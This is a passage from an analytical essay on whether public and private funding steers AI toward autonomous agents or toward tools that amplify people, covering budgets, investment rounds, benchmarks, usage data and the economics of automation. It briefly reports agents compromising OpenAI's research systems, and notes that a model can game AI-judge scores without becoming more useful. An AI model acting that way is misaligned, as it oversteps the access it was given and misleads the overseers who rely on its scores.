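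The appropriators objected mainly to one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the department for having committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress provided them. Temporary spending measures also extend ordinary appropriations but not programs that depend on reconciliation. The administration's plan would therefore have given military autonomy more money than ever, but not a steady supply of it. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a drone factory would care about both the amount and the steadiness of funding.

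Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if new money doesn't come, officials would consider how many "exquisite weapons" to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Such cuts would be better evidence of military demand than the $54.6 billion request, because the request didn't require the department to give up anything.

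### The civilian accounts

Civilian agencies have no equivalent of the one-third goal, and their spending is harder to divide between machine autonomy and human amplification. The federal NITRD accounts divide it by subject, but the subjects have changed.

| Fiscal years | AI | Robotics | Human interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2016 | No separate heading | No separate heading | Combined with information management |
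| 2017 to 2019 | Partly under "robotics and intelligent systems" | "Robotics and intelligent systems" | Human interaction, communication and augmentation |
| From 2020 | Separate heading | Robotics and autonomous systems | Same as before |
| Amount in 2024 | $2,237 million | $500 million | $700 million |

These changes rule out a reliable comparison over the whole period since 2000. The old human-interaction heading included the management of large collections of data, so its totals overstate research on how people use computers. There are no AI totals before 2020 because agencies reported the work under other subjects. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on federal figures, shows civilian spending on AI research roughly tripling between 2018 and 2022. Much of that growth was surely new money, since Congress and the White House had made AI a priority, but some may reflect agencies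 starting to label work they already supported as AI.

Two programs show how the headings overlap. In 2011 several agencies began the National Robotics Initiative to develop "co-robots" that would work beside people and assist them. A robot that steadies a surgeon's hand belongs under robotics in the accounts, though it amplifies the surgeon. Since 2020 the National Science Foundation has set up AI research institutes, typically with about $20 million each over five years. One of them, AI-CARING, develops systems to help older people and the relatives and nurses who look after them, so much of its purpose is amplification, even though it counts as AI research.

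In 2024, amplification would have received as much money as autonomy if about $1.02 billion of the AI money, or 46 percent, had gone to systems that help people. With a lower share, autonomy would have received more. This assumes that all the robotics money supported autonomy and all the augmentation money supported amplification. Counting some of the robotics money as amplification, as the example of co-robots suggests, would lower the threshold.

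Nobody has published the share of public AI money that goes to autonomy rather than amplification, and much of it probably funds basic methods that either kind of system can use. How those methods are then used depends on who can pay to turn them into products, and since the mid-2010s private investors have had far more money for that than NITRD's agencies.

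## Private capital and the push for agents, 2015–2026

When OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which is close to what Licklider and Engelbart meant by amplification. OpenAI's April 2018 charter had a different emphasis. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the laboratory meant to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

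### A goal stated in terms of work

By that definition, a program that doubled every scientist's output but needed the scientist at each step would not be AGI. The charter allowed for such programs on the way to AGI, and its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. But it made autonomy the goal and used paid human work as the standard for judging whether OpenAI had reached it.

Other companies arrived at similar goals. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" as a system that could complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. Google long presented its Gemini models as a source of answers. Montti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that by September 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was describing a shift toward AI that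 gets things done for users.

Some people inside the industry dissented. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, and contrasted this with rivals who hoped to automate all valuable work. At Google, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may arrive as societies of agents and people whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model.

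OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles in April 2026 with less emphasis on AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The company's research plans have meanwhile become more specific about autonomy, and now include an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How private money overtook public money

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit received only a little over $130 million in donations. Its leaders decided they needed more computing power than donors would pay for, and in 2019 they set up a subsidiary that could offer investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion round from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, almost ten times what the federal government spent on all computing research in 2024.

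| Spending | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2024 | 2.2 |
| All federal computing research, fiscal 2024 | 11.2 |
| Private investment in US AI companies, 2024 (Stanford's AI Index) | 109 |
| Alphabet's research and development, 2025 | about 61 |
| Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment, 2025 | about 91 |
| OpenAI's round of February 2026 | 110 |

These sums measure different things. Investors' money pays for chips, sales staff and operating losses as well as research, and some of what Amazon and Nvidia put into OpenAI returns to them when OpenAI buys their computing. The figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from the annual report it filed in early 2026 and cover everything from phones to driverless taxis. But these differences are too small to explain the gap. Even if only a tenth of Alphabet's research budget had gone to AI, that would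 still have been nearly three times what the government spent on AI research in 2024.

These figures show that private companies now have far more influence than public agencies over which kind of AI gets built, although, like the federal accounts, they don't separate autonomy from amplification. Companies might use that influence to favor autonomy because of how they sell, test and train their models.

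### Selling work instead of software

Software companies usually charge by the user. Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant for large businesses at $30 per user per month, or $360 a year. A company that sells an agent can instead compare the agent's price with the salary of a person who would otherwise do the job. The venture capital firm Sequoia made this argument to founders in 2024, contrasting a software market worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a services market worth trillions. Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 to automate all work, estimated its potential market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn.

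OpenAI's own staff are an example of spending on that scale. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000, about 400 times the price of a Copilot subscription. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and few employers have as much reason to use its products, so other companies may never spend this way. But investors who see these figures can imagine customers spending as much on agents as on employees.

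This is good evidence for the labor-saving explanation as an account of what investors hope for, but weaker evidence of what they will earn. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition will push the price down toward the cost of computing, and customers will keep most of the savings on wages.

The comparison with wages also makes amplification look less valuable than it is. Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and a tool raises that person's output by a tenth. The employer gains about $10,000 worth of work, many times what Copilot costs. The seller has trouble proving this gain, because the employee's output also depends on many other things. A customer who buys an agent to settle insurance claims, however, can count the settled claims. The labor-saving explanation therefore depends partly on the measurable-results explanation, because a vendor can more easily charge for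 results that a customer can count.

### Scores for finishing alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, produces one of the field's best-known measures of progress. It times people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to how long people needed. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The tasks test skills used in research or software engineering, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this horizon doubles every four months.

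METR's measure gives no credit for working well with someone. A model that recognizes when an expert should make a choice, and stops to ask, scores no better than one that fails. METR had good reason to design it this way, because how dangerous a model could be depends heavily on what it can do unsupervised. But companies and investors can read the same graph as a record of commercial progress. It is hard to trace how much money the graph has attracted, though no measure of improvement in people's thinking has received comparable attention.

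A longer horizon is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need for it. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

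The writer Ramez Naam argues that such benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation for September 2026 gave 26.7 hours as the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its employees' real work, so that estimate was about 12 minutes. Part of the gap arises because the extrapolation describes the best model anywhere, not necessarily the one OpenAI's employees used. When Naam compared estimates for the same model, the ratio fell to 33. Employees may also widen the gap by giving agents tasks that nobody could complete. Even so, a ratio of 33 suggests that a high score for working alone can greatly overstate how much a person can leave to an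 agent in practice.

METR has been widening its tests, and its newest results, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded them. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Newer models had still risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These tests address part of Naam's objection, but they still measure what a model produces by itself. A test of collaboration would have compared evaluations that METR's researchers designed with and without the model.

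### Practice without a partner

Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behavior that earned higher scores more likely. A program can score a math answer or a piece of code in seconds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by checking final answers to math problems and running the model's code against tests.

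Practice with people costs far more. A hundred thousand ten-minute conversations would take nearly 17,000 hours of people's time, and the developer would still have to decide how well each one had gone. Companies have long paid people to judge AI, and OpenAI used such ratings to train the models behind ChatGPT. But those raters mostly compared single answers, which is much cheaper than having people complete a project with the model and finding out whether it helped them.

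One response is to simulate users during training. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to train a model on the likely course of a conversation instead of its next reply. The model proposes a response, and a second model playing the user continues the conversation several times. The first model's reward depends on how well these simulated conversations turn out, so a question that delays the answer can earn a high reward if it prevents a misunderstanding later.

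The trained model performed 18.5 percent better on average than the comparison models on tasks such as writing a document, and AI judges rated it 46.3 percent more interactive. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. The time saving matters most, because a model that asks more questions could easily have taken up more of their time.

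Training an assistant with simulated users can also fail to make it better at helping real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each practiced with. One practiced with a language model told to play a human, and another with a model the researchers had trained on what real people typed in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a study with 283 participants, the first assistant won 51 percent of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the second won 58 percent.

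The role-player was too cooperative and wrote well-organized messages, whereas real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Using a larger language model as the role-player didn't clearly help, but enlarging the simulator trained on real conversations did. In creative writing, the assistant trained with that simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the graders' requirements than the one trained with the role-player. But in math and coding, where a program can check the result, the difference was not statistically significant.

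These results suggest that training for collaboration is possible but more expensive than training for solitary work. The large AI companies have far more real conversations than WildChat contains, so they could build better simulated users than university researchers can. But they still have no equivalent of the answer key used to grade math problems. Suh and colleagues used two other AI models to score each practice conversation, and a model can learn to earn higher scores this way without becoming more useful to people.

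This mechanism supports a version of the measurable-results explanation that did not exist in the 1970s, when ARPA's managers used scores to decide which speech-understanding research to keep. In reinforcement learning, scores directly change the machine, so it improves fastest at tasks whose results a program can check.

### What workers want and what start-ups build

None of these mechanisms requires anyone to ask workers what help they would like. Between January and May 2025, a Stanford University team that included Erik Brynjolfsson surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their jobs (Shao et al., 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents*). Each worker rated how much they would like an AI agent to take over a task, and 52 AI experts judged whether current agents could do it.

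Workers and experts also chose how much human involvement each task should have, on a five-level scale.

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent does the whole task |
| H2 | Minimal input at a few points |
| H3 | Equal partnership with the agent |
| H4 | Substantial input, which the agent needs in order to succeed |
| H5 | Continuous involvement throughout the task |

Workers favored automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks, even after the researchers asked them to think about losing their jobs and about how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. But in 45.2 percent of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For 47.5 percent of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

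The researchers then matched the tasks with products from technology start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large early-stage investor. They found that 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers did not much want automated. Agents could already do some of these tasks but not others.

The other 59 percent of the matches were on tasks that workers did want to hand over, so start-ups were not ignoring workers' wishes. The 41 percent is also a share of matches rather than of money invested, and one well-funded company could receive more than dozens of small ones. Y Combinator's start-ups may differ from those of other investors, and workers who had used few agents in early 2025 could not easily judge what it would be like to work with one as a partner. Employers, who usually buy the software, did not take part. The popularity of equal partnership is the stronger finding for this history,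 because the ways of testing and training agents described above give developers little reason to aim for it.

### Delegation and collaboration in practice

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed published record of whether people delegate to an AI model or work with it. It uses the company's Claude model to classify samples of anonymized conversations. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, or does little except report errors for Claude to fix. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude over several turns, or asks Claude to check work the user has done.

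| Data from | Setting | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude.ai, the chat service | 43% | 57% |
| August 2025 | Claude.ai | 49% | 47% |
| August 2025 | Businesses' own software, connected to Claude | 77% | 12% |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | 45% | 52% |

Delegation overtook collaboration on the chat service in the summer of 2025, but collaboration was ahead again by November (Anthropic, January 2026). Collaboration increased slightly again in February 2026, both on the chat service and in businesses' software (Anthropic, March 2026). Over the fourteen months from the first sample to the latest, chat users did not move steadily toward autonomy, even though the models became much more capable.

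The difference between business use through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and use on Claude.ai is larger than any change over time. Anthropic found that 77 percent of business use through the API followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Part of that difference comes from the products, because companies use the API so that their software can send requests without anyone typing them, while a chat window requires a person to type. The form in which a company sells a model therefore influences whether a person takes the next step, much as the default setting did in the cockpit assistant.

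A rising share of augmentation in chat doesn't rule out a rise in autonomy overall, because people who want to delegate may be moving to products built for it. In Anthropic's 2025 study of programmers, automation made up 79 percent of conversations in Claude Code, its coding agent, but 49 percent of coding conversations on Claude.ai. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) began to publish separate results for chat and for Cowork, an agent for office work, which should make such a shift easier to see. It also introduced a survey to learn how people think AI is changing their jobs, which records of conversations can't show.

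The labels differ slightly from this history's definitions. Asking Claude to explain a subject would count as amplification under both, because the user keeps the initiative. But a user who repeatedly reports errors is judging each result and deciding what to send back, which is more human steering than the word "automation" suggests.

### Automating the researchers

Leading AI companies are now trying to automate their own research. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a system as capable as a research intern by September 2026 and one that could do more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI systems design better successors, which then do the same. Such a process might speed up progress sharply.

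OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the time, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had still required at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

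In November, OpenAI published an update, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate had at least doubled in seven months, which strongly supports the performance explanation for this kind of work. But the rate varied greatly by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

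Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 described a larger role for people. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory had found no significant acceleration in its overall progress. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Judged by who makes the decisions, such help may still be amplification.

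METR reached a bolder conclusion about Anthropic. It judged that the company's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. These figures come from a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR discloses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and reports that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret what they saw.

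Agents do worse when they have to find the idea as well as carry it out. Epoch AI, a research institute, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, a small sample of research, but its result agrees with OpenAI's finding that agents did little high-level planning.

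As of late 2026, the automated research systems this money had funded were partly autonomous. Agents chose most of the small steps, but people still chose the problems and often intervened.

### The companies' case

Pattie Maes made the companies' simplest argument for agents in 1997, when she said that people often want a job done and don't want to do it better themselves. Many businesses that connect their software to Claude have evidently concluded the same about routine office work.

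OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced AI so that more people can use it, to help secure critical infrastructure, and to defend against dangerous agents. It also argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment may need more research than human specialists can do in time.

OpenAI's leaders present greater machine autonomy as compatible with human control. The company argues that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, because people will set the direction, make the trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. A researcher who directs a dozen agents can try more ideas than one who writes all the code. On this view, autonomy and amplification don't conflict, because the machine's autonomy increases what the person in charge can do.

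The argument fits 2026 fairly well, because agents were doing little of the planning. It is less convincing about the future OpenAI is funding. Licklider also assigned goals and judgments to people, but he expected that division to last only until machines could handle both. If agents learn to plan research, a company facing competition will have the same financial reasons to delegate planning that it had to delegate coding. OpenAI intends its automated researcher to work under human supervision, but someone who supervises hundreds of agents can examine only a small part of their work.

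OpenAI acknowledges much of the risk. It has admitted that it does "not yet know" how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). It also wrote that it could not assume safety research would keep pace, even though automated safety research is one of its main reasons for going ahead. In the summer of 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research systems. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay for the sake of control.

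### Money for collaboration

A few investors have backed companies that describe their goal as collaboration. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Its founders wrote that they wanted to build systems that work with people rather than focus only on fully autonomous ones. In January 2026 a new company, humans&, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Its founders, who came from Anthropic, xAI, Google and Stanford, proposed to train models to help groups of people work together, which is perhaps the closest any current company comes to Engelbart's goal.

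Both sums were first rounds for companies with little or nothing to sell, so the labor-saving explanation can't fully account for what investors will fund. Together they exceed total federal spending on AI research in 2024 but amount to about 2 percent of OpenAI's February 2026 round. The companies may also move away from their original aims. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, lets researchers and businesses adapt existing models, and they can use it to build autonomous agents as easily as assistants.

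Foundations have made longer commitments. In July 2025, a group that included the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group pledged $1 billion over 15 years through a new organization, NextLadder Ventures. It supports AI tools for people such as public defenders, parole officers and social workers, so they can help more of the people who depend on them. That October, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network started Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program. Its subjects include work, education, democracy and the arts, and only part of the money is likely to pay for tools. The Future of Life Foundation supports amplification more directly, but on a much smaller scale. Its 2025 fellowship paid participants $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks of work on AI that improves human reasoning.

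The two large programs average about $167 million a year over their terms. Federal agencies reported more than four times as much, $700 million, under human interaction, communication and augmentation in 2024, so the government remains a larger sponsor of amplification than these foundations. About 1,100 researchers, each using computing at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, would use $167 million worth in a year.

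## Whether employers and tax rules pay for too much automation

An employer who buys an agent because it costs less than a salary usually makes a sensible choice for the company. Whether it also benefits the economy depends on what the displaced workers do next, and on whether the salary and the agent's price reflect their real costs. Much of the recent debate among economists relies on a model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale.

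### A hundred clerks and 30 cents

The model treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine. Automating a task displaces the people who did it, but it also lowers costs, which raises demand for other tasks that people still do. New technology can also create tasks for people, as solar panels did for electricians. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains that in the model, new tasks always raise the demand for labor. Automation always reduces labor's share of income, but it can raise or lower wages, depending largely on how much it lowers costs.

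A company adopts a machine for a task when

machine's cost ÷ machine's output < worker's cost ÷ worker's output

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each cost $60,000 and settle 6,000 claims a year, so each claim costs $10 to settle. If software can settle one for $9.70, the insurer will replace the clerks to save 30 cents a claim, or $180,000 a year, which is enough to pay for three similar jobs elsewhere. Software that cost $2 a claim would displace just as many clerks but save $4.8 million a year, enough for 80 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so" automation because it displaces workers but saves very little.

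The example shows that a small saving can displace many workers, but it doesn't show that the insurer made a mistake. If the clerks soon find work that is worth as much, the economy gains the 30 cents. The decision is wasteful only if something distorts the insurer's cost comparison.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow American employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers by automation, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They inferred the changes in tasks from industry data, so their estimates may count some other causes of labor's falling share of income as automation.

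### Taxes on clerks and software

Taxes are the distortion economists can measure most easily. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo compared American taxes on labor and capital with the rates that would be best in their model. The effective tax rate on a machine is the gap between what the investment earns and what investors keep after tax.

| | Around 2000 | 2010s | After the 2017 tax law | Best rate in the model |
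|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | about 20% | 10% | 5% | 26.65% (all capital) |
| Labor | not given here | 25.5–33.5% | not given here | 18.22% |

Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4.02 percent. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of a 0.38 percent increase in consumption, because people who take jobs give up time they valued and many of the machines they replace were nearly worth buying.

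Tax rules have since become more favorable to investment in machines. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment and most purchased software in the first year. Companies can also immediately deduct the cost of research and software development done in the United States. Wages are deductible too, but employers and workers each pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most of them.

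If the insurer's $60,000 cost per clerk includes the employer's payroll tax, the tax accounts for about $4,260 of it. Without that tax, a claim would cost $9.29, and the insurer would keep its clerks. But the clerks would probably receive part of the tax cut as higher pay, so the insurer would save less.

Bonus depreciation lets a company take its deductions sooner but doesn't make them larger, so it matters less than its name suggests. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a $100,000 machine eventually saves its buyer $21,000 in tax with or without it. With interest at 5 percent, deducting the full price at once instead of in five equal yearly installments is worth about $1,900. The payroll tax on one clerk is more than twice that every year. Companies that rent an AI agent by the month could already deduct the fee as they paid it, so the 2025 law mainly helps companies that buy chips to run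 the agents.

In a comment published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, Eric Zwick agreed that taxes on capital had fallen but questioned the paper's assumption about how strongly investment responds to them. The paper used an elasticity of 0.65, meaning that a 1 percent rise in the share of returns that investors keep increases the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14. Robert Hall went further and suggested that, if the supply of capital were perfectly elastic, the best tax rate on it would be about 10 percent. That matches the paper's estimate of the actual rate in the 2010s, so by Hall's reasoning machines were not undertaxed until the 2017 tax law.

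There is also little direct evidence that low taxes on machines cause companies to replace people. Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper did not compare countries or industries with different tax rates. Zwick cited studies showing that companies that bought more equipment because of bonus depreciation also increased total payroll, and that employment in the affected areas stayed the same or rose. Another study found that such companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

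The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that critics of self-checkout machines overlook the other work cashiers could do. That is a fair objection about any single machine, but Acemoglu and colleagues' model does let workers move to other tasks. The losses in the model arise because taxes and other labor market problems already keep employment too low. The evidence supports their claim that American taxes favor machines over workers, but it doesn't support a confident estimate of how much automation those taxes cause.

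### Paying more than the next-best job

Wages can also create a distortion. Some jobs pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract or because the employer pays extra to discourage shirking. Economists call the difference a rent, which excludes pay for rare skills or dangerous conditions.

Suppose, leaving taxes aside, that the insurer's clerks could earn only $45,000 in their next-best jobs. Their work on a claim costs the economy $7.50 in lost output elsewhere, although the insurer pays $10. Software at $9.70 a claim saves the insurer $180,000 a year but costs the clerks $1.5 million in pay, so the economy loses $1.32 million. The insurer automates because it compares the price of the software with the clerks' wages rather than with the value of their next-best work.

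Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that this happens often, because companies save the most by automating jobs with high rents. They studied American wages from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of workers exposed to automation, the largest wage losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's pay, where workers had well-paid jobs to lose. These groups also moved away from jobs with low quit rates, which are another sign of rents. On average, the jobs they lost paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives.

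They estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 percent over the period, and that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain. The estimate depends on separating rents from skills that don't appear in the data. It also assumes wages don't adjust fully. If workers and employers could bargain efficiently, the clerks would accept lower pay before the insurer bought software that left both sides worse off, and the waste would disappear. Where such bargaining fails, though, rents give a clearer reason to call the automation a market failure than the size of a layoff does.

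### The Turing Trap and research fashions

In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson also argues that workers lose economic and political power as machines become better substitutes for them. If AI amplifies their abilities instead, employers still need them, and they can insist on a share of what they help produce. The trap is that people who have lost this power have no way to demand a different technology or a larger share of its benefits. Redistribution can make up for lost wages, but only if the owners of the machines agree to it or others can still force them to.

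Brynjolfsson blames technologists, business executives and policymakers for excess incentives to automate. Technologists have long treated imitating people as the test of intelligence. Executives often find it easier to replace a worker within an existing process than to redesign the process around new abilities.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar argument about research. They think that computer scientists' attachment to artificial general intelligence draws money and talent toward automation, and that start-ups follow because large AI companies may buy their products or the start-ups themselves. They may be right, but they don't measure how much money this attachment redirects. Beliefs also don't always determine spending. At ARPA, Licklider expected machines to dominate thinking eventually, but he still gave priority to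 research on human-computer partnership.

### Who programs the machine tool

David Noble, a historian who taught at MIT, gave the best-known account of a sponsor choosing one kind of automation over another. After the Second World War, engineers looked for ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal into parts. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements. The machine could then repeat them to make more parts.

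From 1949, the Air Force paid MIT to develop numerical control. With this method, a programmer described a part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the machine, so nobody had to cut the first part by hand. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, lecture notes on an essay by Noble. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small companies.

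Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) argues that numerical control won because the Air Force created a market for it and managers preferred it, not because it was technically or economically superior. Managers preferred it partly because the alternative, record-playback, left skilled machinists in control of production. The book describes a mid-1960s film in which the Air Force promoted numerical control to top managers. In the film, a manager sketches a part at his desk and barks "Orders to the plant!" into a microphone, and the system turns his words into computer commands.

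The two methods differed less in autonomy than this history might suggest. Either machine cut metal by itself once it had its instructions, and a single recording could replace much of a machinist's labor. The methods differed in whether a machinist on the shop floor or a programmer in an office supplied those instructions. Noble's case is therefore mainly about who controls an autonomous machine.

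The Air Force also had a technical reason for its choice. Aircraft designers wanted curved parts that a machinist could hardly cut accurately even once, and record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had done. EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes the success of numerical control both to its ability to automate general-purpose tools and to the greater control it gave managers. Nobody can say how well record-playback would have worked with another $62 million in funding, because industry largely abandoned it.

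Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, exchanged letters about the book with James Fallows, who had reviewed it. Kuttner accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from metal cutting, but said they had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Most were in small job shops, where he thought numerical control had done "the opposite of deskilling". Fallows praised the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

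Kuttner had a business interest in the technology and was describing it after cheaper computers had made it affordable for small shops. Even so, his objection limits what Noble's case can prove. Air Force funding determined which method industry developed, but not who would control it 30 years later.

### Inventions and new jobs

Noble studied one invention, while Autor, Chin and colleagues studied nearly a century of American patents in *New Frontiers* (2024). To find new kinds of work, they compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles. "Technician, fingernail" appeared in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

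They then used software to compare the wording of every patent from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. A patent could count as both or neither. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of personal appearance workers, and a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the tasks of mail handlers.

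Most Americans now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. New job titles appeared most often in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. Employment and total wages grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Researchers tested whether inventions caused these changes by using breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later ones. They found that augmentation caused new work and job growth, and that automation reduced employment without creating new work.

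Before about 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, with some in low-paid services. Automation's damage to employment also seems to have increased since 1980, while the benefits of augmentation have not. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough to settle that comparison.

This is the best evidence that the direction of invention matters for workers, but it doesn't show who paid for the inventions or whether anyone paid for too much automation. Augmentation here is also broader than amplification, since it includes inventions like solar panels, which create work for electricians without helping them think or decide. The same occupations also tended to receive both kinds of patent, so a sponsor could not simply choose occupations to augment and leave the rest to automation.

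### Jobs since ChatGPT

The patent data end in 2018, before generative AI. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to augment their own work.

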